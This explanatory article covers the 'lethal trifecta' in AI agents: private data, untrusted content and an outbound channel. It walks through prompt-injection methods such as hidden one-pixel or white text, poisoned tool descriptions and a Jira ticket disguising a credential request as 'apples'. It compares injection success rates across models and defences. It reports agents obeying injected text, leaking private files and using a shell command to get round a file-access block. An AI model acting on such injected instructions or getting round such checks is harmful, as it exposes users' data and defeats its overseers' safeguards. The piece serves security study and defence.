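# The lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and external communication in AI agents

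## The three capabilities and why their combination allows theft

The lethal trifecta is a combination of three capabilities in an AI agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. When an agent has all three, an attacker who can get it to read their text may be able to make it send them the private data. Simon Willison, a programmer and independent AI researcher, named the combination in May 2025 and published a full definition that June. The underlying weakness predates the name, and researchers writing in 2026 still treat it as unsolved.

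### Agents, tools and the harness

An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a user's task. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that reads email, queries a database or fetches a web page. The model only produces text. When that text takes the form of a tool call, the harness (the ordinary software around the model) checks any permissions the developer has set, runs the call and adds the result to the context. The context is all the text the model receives at one step: the developer's instructions, the user's request, the history so far, tool results and any notes from memory. The model then processes the whole context again and produces either another tool call or a final answer.

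When a user asks for a summary of the week's mail, the agent may make a dozen tool calls to answer that one request, and the user never sees most of the text they return.

Users can also add their own tools, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) describes as an open standard that lets agents use external tools, resources and prompts. A user can connect an email tool from one supplier and a file-search tool from another to the same agent, and quite possibly nobody has reviewed the combination.

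Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published on 16 June of that year, listed the capabilities as follows:

- access to the user's private data, which he noted is one of the commonest reasons for having tools at all
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images could reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that someone could use to steal the data

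Willison calls the theft exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone not entitled to it. He counts any tool that can load an image from a web server, or even show the user a link to click, as an outbound channel, because the address of the image or link can carry the stolen text.

Developers add each of these three capabilities on purpose, and an assistant without them would be of little use.

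### One sequence of tokens

A language model receives everything in its context, including the user's request and any web page the agent has just fetched, as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it reads and writes. Nothing in the sequence forces the model to treat the request as a command and the page as mere information. Language models are useful because they follow instructions in text, and Willison argues that they do so whoever wrote the instructions. That claim is too strong for current models, which refuse many familiar attacks, though not reliably. A prompt injection is an attack in which the model follows instructions hidden in untrusted content as if the user had given them.

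Developers use markers to label each stretch of text in the model's input with a role, such as system, user or tool. Training is supposed to teach the model to use tool output as information and never follow instructions in it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers such labels, along with delimiters and written warnings, good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

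Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied why role markers fail in several models. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of the role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activations which marker was present. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the marker. They then gave the models real users' messages under the marker for tool output. The classifier still put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, so the models internally represent text that sounds like a user's as user text, even when it is marked as tool output.

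The same measure predicted whether attacks on agents succeeded. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file, varying only the framing around the command. The attack succeeded in 2 per cent of attempts where the command registered least as user text and in 70 per cent where it registered most. They conclude that when models resist an injection, they mostly do so by recognising a known attack pattern rather than tracking where the text came from, so a new phrasing can get past them. They probed only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the finding may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

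Other researchers have measured how well models separate instructions from data, or tried to improve that separation. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) examined nine models and found none with a dedicated mechanism for doing so. Prompt engineering, prompt optimisation and fine-tuning all failed to produce a model that separated the two reliably and was still useful. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the architecture by rotating the embeddings of data tokens (the vectors that represent them inside the model), so the same word is represented differently in data than in an instruction. Models with this change scored better on separation even without special safety training. However, the change doesn't guarantee separation, and the harness still has to label text correctly as instructions or data before the model receives it.

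### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection in September 2022 after an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website builds its query by pasting whatever a visitor typed into a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a username can make the database delete a table or reveal its contents. The attack works because the website mixes an outsider's data with its own instructions, as a developer does when pasting an email into a prompt.

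Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer fixes the structure of the command and passes the visitor's text separately, so the database can never interpret that text as a command. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) hoped for a similar fix for language models, with one input for instructions and others for data. One GPT-3 model already had separate inputs of this kind, but text in the data input could still override the instructions. In April 2023, Willison added a note to the post saying that the fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architectures of the time.

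SQL's grammar lets a database's parser separate code from data. Natural language has no such rules, as *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, so a model has difficulty separating instructions from data. Developers also train the model to follow instructions wherever they appear.

For this reason, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre now objects to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, argues that the comparison misleads security professionals into expecting a complete fix, when a language model only ever predicts the next token. The post prefers the idea of a confused deputy, a program with privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but the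 post argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should assume that the trick will sometimes work and limit what the model can do. Willison's three capabilities are in effect the powers that matter for theft.

### Prompt injection is not jailbreaking

Many people use "prompt injection" to mean a user typing clever text to get a chatbot to drop its safety rules. Willison (2024) calls that jailbreaking and explains the difference in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*. On his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking is an attack on the safety filters inside the model, while prompt injection is an attack on an application that requires untrusted text to be joined to the developer's trusted prompt.

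The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in the attacks that concern the trifecta. The worst result of a jailbreak is often embarrassment for the vendor. Willison worries that developers who confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection will dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for someone else. Even researchers don't use the terms consistently. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's text imitates a more privileged role.

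### An assistant that reads the inbox

In a hypothetical case, Nadia runs a small architecture practice and has an assistant with tools to read her inbox, search the practice's private files and send email. Every morning she asks it to go through the new messages and deal with anything routine.

An attacker sends her an email that looks like a supplier's query. Partway down, the attacker asks the assistant to find the practice's client contracts and send them to an address the attacker controls.

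The harness runs the inbox tool and adds the new messages, including the attacker's, to the context. Nothing has gone wrong yet, because the assistant is supposed to read mail. The context now holds both Nadia's request to deal with routine matters and a passage from the attacker that reads like a routine matter. The model may ignore the passage or flag it. If it instead treats the passage as part of the task, it outputs a call to the file search. The harness confirms that the assistant may search these files and runs the call, which adds the contracts to the context. The model then calls the email tool with the attacker's address. The harness confirms that the assistant may send email and sends the contracts, and Nadia gets a note saying that her inbox is up to date.

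The attacker never logged in, held no password and ran no code on Nadia's machine. She had approved every kind of tool call the assistant made. The harness confirmed that the assistant was allowed to act but did not check whose instructions it was following.

A very similar attack worked in a test described in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026). The user asks an agent to check the mail and handle what needs handling. The attacker, posing as a business partner, has sent an email asking for audit-related messages. The agent passes them to a separate skill (an installable add-on), which emails them to the attacker. None of the skills is malicious. The test favours the attacker in one respect, since he knows which skills the user has installed and can name the one he wants.

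### Taking one capability away

Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, claimed that removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the theft. This is true in Nadia's case, but each capability is harder to remove than it sounds, and removing it still leaves the attacker some options.

Suppose Nadia removes the assistant's access to private data. Disconnecting the file search is not enough, because the inbox is private too. The Economist pointed out in September 2025, in an article that Mint reprinted, that an inbox is both private and untrusted, so any system with access to one already has two of the three capabilities. Nadia would have to move the assistant to a public enquiries address with nothing confidential in it. The attacker could then steal nothing of value, but he could still get the assistant to send email in the practice's name, for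 instance to tell a client that the bank details have changed.

If she removes untrusted content, the assistant reads only messages that she and her staff have written. The attacker's passage never enters the context, so he has to use older methods, such as deceiving Nadia herself or breaking into a colleague's account. A colleague who unknowingly forwards the supplier's query would still expose the assistant to the passage. Most of the mail she wants help with comes from outsiders, so the assistant could no longer read it.

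Removing external communication means removing the email tool and every other outbound channel. This includes web access, or at least the agent's freedom to choose addresses, because if the agent requests a page on the attacker's site and the web address ends in a password, the password appears in the attacker's logs. With these channels closed, the attacker's passage can still make the model search the files, but the contracts get no further than Nadia's screen. The attacker can still cause harm inside her system, for example by making the assistant leave an overdue invoice out of its summary or urge her to ring a number that he answers.

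The Economist is more cautious than Willison, saying that removing one element greatly reduces the possibility of harm. The two statements are compatible. Willison's is nearly true by definition, because an attacker cannot receive data through a channel that does not exist. The Economist's allows for harms other than theft and for the difficulty of confirming that a capability has been removed.

Willison limits the trifecta to data theft. An agent whose tools can do damage without leaking anything has, in his words, "a whole other set of problems", and exposure to malicious instructions may be enough to trigger them. If Nadia's assistant could delete files, an attacker could have them deleted without any outbound channel. The trifecta is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of data theft, because the language model still has to follow the injected instruction and the harness still has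 to allow the calls.

### Where the name came from

The day before Willison named prompt injection, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a text, instead obeyed an instruction inside it. GPT-3 did so even when the prompt warned that this might happen. Willison has always said that he named the flaw but did not discover it, and the Economist reports that others coined the term independently.

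In Goodside's examples, the hostile text went straight into the prompt. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker other than the user plants instructions in a web page, document or email and waits for someone else's application to retrieve them. The researchers showed it working against Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. They expected, but had not yet seen, attacks on personal assistants that read emails, access personal data and send emails. Such assistants have all three capabilities of the trifecta, which was named two years later. The researchers also noted that an injection could copy itself into an application's memory and so outlast the session. Some writers now propose persistent memory as a fourth capability.

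Willison's list of systems in which researchers had found this kind of data theft has fourteen entries, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025, and includes Google Bard, Slack and xAI's Grok. Vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel. Three more cases followed in May and June 2025, and Willison's weblog collects his posts about them under the tag "lethal-trifecta". On 23 May, writing about GitLab's Duo chatbot, he described the combination without naming it. On 26 May, writing about GitHub's MCP server, he called it "the lethal trifecta for prompt injection". He used the phrase again on 11 June for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and published the full definition on 16 June.

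He chose the words partly for their obscurity. People had guessed wrongly at the meaning of "prompt injection", but nobody can guess what the three things in a lethal trifecta are, so he hoped that they would look it up. The rule has a precedent, which a reader pointed out to him that August. Since 2019, developers of the Chromium browser have had a rule to combine no more than two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

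The term's obscurity has only partly kept its meaning fixed. TechTarget's *The agentic AI 'lethal trifecta'* tells security chiefs that the field has no agreed definition. It gives Willison's three capabilities as the usual ones, then lists properties that other experts substitute, including the power to change other company systems, the pursuit of long-term goals without renewed human consent, and unpredictable running costs. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) credits Willison and keeps his terms. *ASTELD* (2026) attributes the phrase to Microsoft's security analysis of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that did not exist when Willison wrote his definition, and widens external communication to include acting on external services. The harms it lists under the trifecta include installing software, which an attacker can still do after the user has removed the private data.

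## How an attacker's text reaches an agent, and how often the agent obeys it

An attacker first has to put text somewhere the agent will read it. How hard that is depends on who can write to the places the agent reads, and for most office assistants that includes many strangers.

### Who can write to an agent

Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker can reach an agent without ever contacting the victim. In November 2025 the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated this against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. As Willison reported, the firm made a fake integration guide for an Oracle product and put its instructions in type one pixel high. A developer would have seen an ordinary guide, but the agent also received the tiny text. A site can also send different text to different visitors. When Ayush Paul attacked Claude in 2026, his site showed the hostile text only to visitors that identified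 themselves as Claude, so anyone who opened the page in a browser would have seen nothing odd.

An attacker can target a chosen organisation through email or a web form, and needs only the address. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, offers its clients a form where prospective customers can leave their details. In September 2025 Sasi Levi and Noma Security reported that an attacker could type instructions into that form. The instructions would stay in the client's database until an employee asked the client's AI agent about the new lead and the agent read them. The employee had no particular reason to think of the company's own records as outside text.

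Someone usually gives the agent the document, so the attacker has to make the file look worth reading. Abi Raghuram used such a file against Notion, a workspace application. It was a PDF that contained white text on a white background. Software that extracts text from a PDF usually ignores the text's colour, so the agent received a passage that the user couldn't see.

Coding agents read code comments, documentation and bug reports, and on many public repositories anyone with an account can file a bug report. They may also read the files that come with the packages a project depends on, and hundreds of people the developer has never heard of may have written those packages.

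Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. The harness gives the model a description of each available tool, which the model uses to select tools. The supplier of an MCP tool writes its description. Far fewer people can write these descriptions than can post on the web, but a description can enter the context whenever the tool is connected, even if the model never calls it. Invariant Labs, a security firm, demonstrated attacks through tool descriptions in April 2025 and named them tool poisoning. A supplier can also change the description after the user has approved the tool.

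### A support ticket that asked for apples

Text often passes through several systems before an agent reads it. In August 2025 Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security firm, demonstrated an attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Many companies handle customer queries in Zendesk and track their programmers' work in Jira. They often connect the two, so that a customer's email to the support address automatically becomes a Jira ticket. If a developer at such a company connects Cursor to Jira through MCP and asks it to work on the open tickets, an attacker can get text to the agent just by emailing the support address.

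The attacker's text passes through two legitimate business systems before the agent reads it, without anyone breaking into either. It reaches the agent as a ticket from the company's own tracker, in the same form as the tickets that employees write.

The researchers wanted login tokens from the developer's files. Models tend to refuse a plain request for credentials, so the researchers asked for "apples" in the ticket instead. They described an apple as a long string of characters and listed features that login tokens have. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models mostly resist injections by recognising familiar attacks. The disguised request would also get past a filter that looks for words like "password".

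Current models may well refuse to obey that ticket. But any company that connects its systems this way still has a route from a stranger's email to a programmer's machine. To know what its agent is exposed to, the company has to trace who could have written each piece of text, because the name of the system holding the text reveals little about who wrote it.

### Why fixed lists of attacks mislead

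Researchers used to test a defence by running a list of known attacks against it and counting how many got through. But a real attacker can see that an attempt has failed and try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who could adapt in this way. Some of the defences added warnings or delimiters to the prompt, some retrained the model and some filtered text. Others relied on a secret, such as a code word that a checking model is told to repeat. If the text it is reading has hijacked the model, it will probably fail to do so. Several of the twelve were defences against jailbreaks rather than prompt injection.

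The researchers use "adaptive attack" to mean a loop in which the attacker writes some texts, tries them on the defended system, scores how close each one came to working, and uses the scores to write the next batch. In one version, they computed the changes to the text from the model's gradients, which requires access to its internals. In another, they used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, and in a third, a language model kept rewriting the most successful attempts. They also ran an online competition with about 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

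Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the papers that introduced those defences had mostly reported success rates near zero. The human competitors got past every defence they faced.

A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. Adaptive attackers won't necessarily beat every later defence nine times in ten, and developers have since begun to test and train against them. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic cites the paper as a reason for using adaptive tests. It has also retired an older benchmark on which its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI has dropped two of its own tests because its recent models pass them almost every time.

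### How often current models obey

The largest public competition took place in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. The British and American governments' AI institutes and several developers helped design the competition. *Your AI agent can be compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The competition also tested whether they could hijack the agent without the user noticing. Every model was vulnerable to at least some of the attacks.

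Gray Swan and its partners then built a benchmark from 28 new scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use. An attack succeeds if it steals private data, destroys data, compromises the system or moves money. Anthropic tested its models on 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked well across several models. Against Opus 5, released in July 2026, an attacker succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 per cent of the time with 15. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent.

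GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's strongest model, obeyed the attacker 3.1 per cent of the time on one attempt and 20.0 per cent within 15 attempts. The best result from a developer other than Anthropic was 16.5 per cent within 15 attempts, for Meta's Muse Spark. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. The set-up therefore doesn't obviously favour Claude, but Anthropic was still testing its own models against its competitors'.

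OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5 per cent within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, against 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from the same arena, but OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810. Sol did worse here than in Anthropic's test, so the larger set is probably harder, and Astra's 8.5 per cent shouldn't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0 per cent. On OpenAI's own automated test of indirect injections, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks, up from 96.23 per cent.

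Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, the budget model in the same family, resisted fewer of the Gray Swan attacks than Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5, and that most of its remaining weakness was in tasks where it operated a screen.

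How often attacks succeed against a model also depends on what it is doing. Anthropic tested coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures and had 200 attempts at each scenario. It tested browsing in 129 environments containing attacks by professional red-teamers (people hired to attack a system to test it), with ten attempts at each. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the model could reason before acting. The filters in the last column are detection software outside the model.

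| Setting | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 7.03% | 0.45% | 0.31% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 7.14% | 0.82% | 2.25% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Browsing, 129 scenarios | 31.5% | 29.7% | 0.93% | 3.70% | 0% |

Mythos 5 looks very safe in the first two rows, but almost a third of attempts against it succeeded in the last. Sonnet 5 resisted attacks best of the four models in browsing but ranked only third in computer use. The effect of reasoning is also inconsistent. For Opus 4.8, it cut the attack success rate in coding from 17.44 to 7.03 per cent, but the rate in browsing was higher with reasoning (31.5 per cent) than without it (17.8 per cent). A buyer therefore can't infer much from one headline rate about how a model will behave in a different product.

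The apparent author of the text matters too. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task with no internet connection and access only to a simulated message board. The board held instructions, apparently from other agents, to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52 per cent of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI had revised the scenario repeatedly to provoke this behaviour, so the 52 per cent figure does not estimate how often Sol would obey such instructions in ordinary use. But Sol obeyed only 3.1 per cent of single attempts on Anthropic's set, and it seems to have been far more likely to obey messages that appeared to come from other agents.

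Attackers did much worse in a public challenge, in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an OpenClaw assistant and make it leak a secret. Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and nobody succeeded. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6, an older model than Opus 4.8, against which 31.5 per cent of browsing attempts succeeded. Irarrázaval had told the assistant never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email, and the challenge involved only one channel and one secret. The professional red-teamers had an easier target because Anthropic turned off the product's usual safeguards and chose environments in which the attack was certain to reach the model.

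### Training a model against an automated attacker

Much of the recent improvement probably comes from adversarial training, in which a developer attacks its own model and trains it on the results. Human testers are too slow to supply enough attacks, so OpenAI trained a model to produce them, as *GPT-Red* (2026) describes.

GPT-Red writes an injection, watches how the target responds and tries again. It trains alongside a set of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, and a defender earns one when it both resists the attack and finishes the user's task. Without the second condition, a defender could score perfectly by refusing to read anything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new methods, which OpenAI then uses to train the models it sells.

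Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios that were new to GPT-Red, while human red-teamers succeeded in only a small share. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in simulation, it got the live agent to cut one item's price to 50 cents, list an expensive new item at the same price and cancel another customer's order.

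An early version found a method called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95 per cent of the time but works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10 per cent of the time. The name suggests that the injected text imitates the model's own reasoning, which would make the method another case of the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections, which come from the user. OpenAI had trained Sol against GPT-Red, so this rate is weak evidence of how well Sol resists other attackers. Attacks in the arena, which arrived in third-party content and mostly came from human competitors, succeeded far more often against the same model.

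Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, argues that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. One reader replied that the paper Schneier relied on was about jailbreaks, and that a model with a different architecture might not have the weakness. The measurements can't settle that dispute, but they do support Schneier's point about specific cases.

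### Detection filters

A detection filter is software outside the model that is designed to recognise attacks. Some filters inspect text before it enters the model's context and others inspect the tool calls the model makes, so an attack may have to get past both.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has both kinds in its auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Probes scan the results of tools such as web search for text that looks like an injected instruction. If they find any, they add a warning to the context before the model reads the result. A classifier then judges each tool call the model proposes and blocks those that look destructive or go outside the user's environment. It also checks whether a destination for code is public or private. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

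Filters help, though the gain varies. In the coding test, the probes cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56 to 0.18 per cent, and the number of scenarios the attacker could break from 13 to 4 out of 40. Against Opus 4.8 in computer use, they cut the rate from 7.14 to 5.11 per cent, but a persistent attacker still succeeded in about as many scenarios (eight out of 14, compared with seven without the probes).

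Auto mode did much better in the browsing test. About 406 of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, and one succeeded with auto mode on. This is strong evidence that the filters stop attacks that would otherwise work. But Anthropic ran the test itself and doesn't say that the red-teamers wrote their attacks to get past auto mode. *The Attacker Moves Second* found earlier evaluations weak because their attacks weren't written to beat the defenses being tested.

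Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked the classifier directly. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12 per cent of them. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, and the miss rate fell to 7 per cent. The second figure was measured partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement didn't come only from memorising examples. Apollo designed the attacks to find failures, so 7 per cent is not an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

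### The Trajectory Labs test

In the same post, on 7 August 2026, Anthropic published the results of a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not show them to Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as stealing data or money. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, 5.83 per cent of attempts succeeded with a comparable review mode on and 19.03 per cent with full access.

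The 720 attempts appear to be per model. Anthropic's wording could mean 240 attempts on each of three Claude models, but 19.03 per cent is 137 out of 720, and no whole number out of 240 gives that percentage.

Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that they should have called the post "defeating the lethal trifecta". Cat Wu, also at Anthropic, had said a few weeks earlier that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". The post is more cautious, saying that auto mode does not eliminate risk because it relies on classification. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

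Willison responded the next day that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He described an attack that he thought auto mode could not stop. In this attack, a software package's documentation includes an instruction to run a helper program before the tests, and the helper steals the data. The command looks routine because the harmful code is inside the helper, which neither the model nor the classifier has read.

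Anthropic's test also provides very little evidence about auto mode, because the attacks rarely succeeded even without it. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was 0.09 per cent, which amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. If auto mode had no effect and the attempts were independent, there would still have been about a one in seven chance of seeing no successes with it on. The test does provide evidence that recent Claude models resist these attacks.

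The attacks were also not adapted to the systems under test. Trajectory Labs had optimised them against Opus 4.7, an earlier model. Because Opus 5 is related to that model, the attacks were harder for it to resist than a random collection would be, but easier than attacks from someone who had studied auto mode.

The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times, so they may not be independent. If they were, zero successes would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a true success rate above about 0.4 per cent. If instead a model that resists a scenario once will nearly always resist it again, the test is closer to 72 observations than 720, and the upper limit rises to about 4 per cent. The correct limit is probably somewhere between the two. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones Trajectory Labs tried.

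On 26 August Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that got the agent to run code without detecting that the code would load the attacker's file. Willison (2026) relays Rehberger's claim that the attack works 80 per cent of the time, and adds that in a few cases auto mode blocked the agent's own attempts to stop the harmful code. The sample behind that figure is tiny. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports three successes in five runs for the main attack, and three in five and four in five for two set-ups of a variant. Three successes in five runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent.

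### Is 99 per cent a failing grade?

Vendors of filters often advertise that they catch 95 or 99 per cent of attacks. Willison has said several times that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the 1 per cent that get through.

If each attempt succeeds with probability 1 per cent and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. With a 5 per cent success rate per attempt, that probability is over 99 per cent. If a filter misses 1 per cent of attacks, the attacker's success rate per attempt may be lower than 1 per cent, because the model may ignore an injection that the filter let through.

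Real attempts aren't independent either. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for a model released in November 2025. A single attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. At least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6 per cent of the time, close to the 38 per cent expected if attempts were independent. For 100 attempts the figure was 63 per cent, well below the expected 99.

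The gap arises because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. In Anthropic's computer-use test, 0.54 per cent of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, which is about 15 successes. All of them were in one of the 14 scenarios, whereas the same number spread at random would have broken about nine. The attacker succeeded in 7.5 per cent of attempts at the vulnerable scenario and failed in all 2,600 attempts at the other 13. An attacker who keeps trying one well-defended agent may therefore get nowhere, but can exploit a weak spot repeatedly after finding one.

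Unlike the attacker in the formula, a real attacker learns from his failures, as GPT-Red does, so his fiftieth attempt may be much better than his first. But he usually can't see how the target responded, and repeated attempts make it more likely that somebody will notice. In Irarrázaval's challenge, one inbox received so many emails that Google suspended the account.

Suppose an attacker who doesn't care whom he robs sends one email to 1,000 companies, each with an agent that obeys the attacker 0.2 per cent of the time. He can expect two successes on average, whether or not the outcomes are correlated, because expected values add up. In practice he would probably get fewer, since the 0.2 per cent for Opus 5 comes from attacks selected for working on many models, and Anthropic measured it with the filters off.

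## How private data comes within reach, and how separate tools combine

When an agent follows an attacker's instructions, the data the attacker can steal depends on what the agent can read, which is usually far more than its task needs.

### Acting as the user

The easiest way to connect an agent to a service is to let it act as the user. The user signs in once, or pastes in a token (a string that a program uses instead of a password), and the agent can then open whatever the user can open. Nadia's assistant needs this morning's messages, but her login covers every message the practice has kept. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) note in *Agents That Know Too Much* that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires. Files are a particular problem because, unlike databases, they usually have no access rules of their own.

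Suppliers make this worse. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools through MCP. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, gives the example of a file tool that gets access to a user's whole home directory when it needs only one project folder. New versions of a server may also request more permissions while keeping those for features the supplier has dropped. The official server for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, offers more than 90 tools, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). Most applications that connect to MCP servers give users no easy way to turn off unwanted tools, and almost all automatically accept any new tools a supplier adds.

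Some of the private data an agent can reach is easy to overlook. Willison reports that when Ayush Paul attacked Claude, he took the user's name, home city and employer from the assistant's memories of earlier conversations. Credentials are often more useful to an attacker. Programmers commonly keep passwords and keys in a project's configuration files, and the file that lists an agent's MCP servers may hold the keys to those services. An attacker who gets those keys can use the services directly, without the agent.

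Blocking the usual way of opening such a file may not be enough to protect it. By default, Google's Antigravity blocks its model from opening files that a project excludes from version control, and programmers normally exclude files containing keys. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the model hit this restriction and then used a shell command to print the file. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) traces this kind of failure to coding agents whose shell commands, inherited credentials and network access all run under one authority.

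### The confused deputy

The National Cyber Security Centre applies the idea of the confused deputy to language models, but the idea dates back at least to 1988. *The Confused Deputy*, which Hardy published that year, tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no right to write to the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

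Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to say which it was using. His remedy was for the user to supply a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user could then pass on only the access he had. (Hardy calls such a reference a capability, which is not Willison's sense of the word.)

An agent is in a worse position than the compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that whether an agent acts on the attacker's request depends on a model whose behaviour varies from run to run.

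Some researchers use the term for a different failure. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which does have access, provides it. Making the agent act with the employee's permissions would fix this, but it wouldn't help Nadia, because the attacker uses her own permissions.

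Common agent software does little to prevent either failure by default. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's payments toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools a model has, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are permitted. In his demonstration, LangChain ran a tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, because the account number was in a valid format. Mellafe Zuvic wrote the call himself, so the demonstration is evidence about the framework, not about how often a model would produce such a call.

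### GitHub: from a public bug report to private files

On GitHub, a repository holds a project's files, and an issue is a bug report or request. For Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up an account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. They connected Claude Desktop, running Claude Opus 4, to the account through GitHub's official server. Then, acting as the attacker, they filed an issue in the public repository asking for more information about the game's author.

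When the user asked Claude to look at the open issues, it read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request, which is a proposed change. Anyone could read the pull request because the game's repository was public. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

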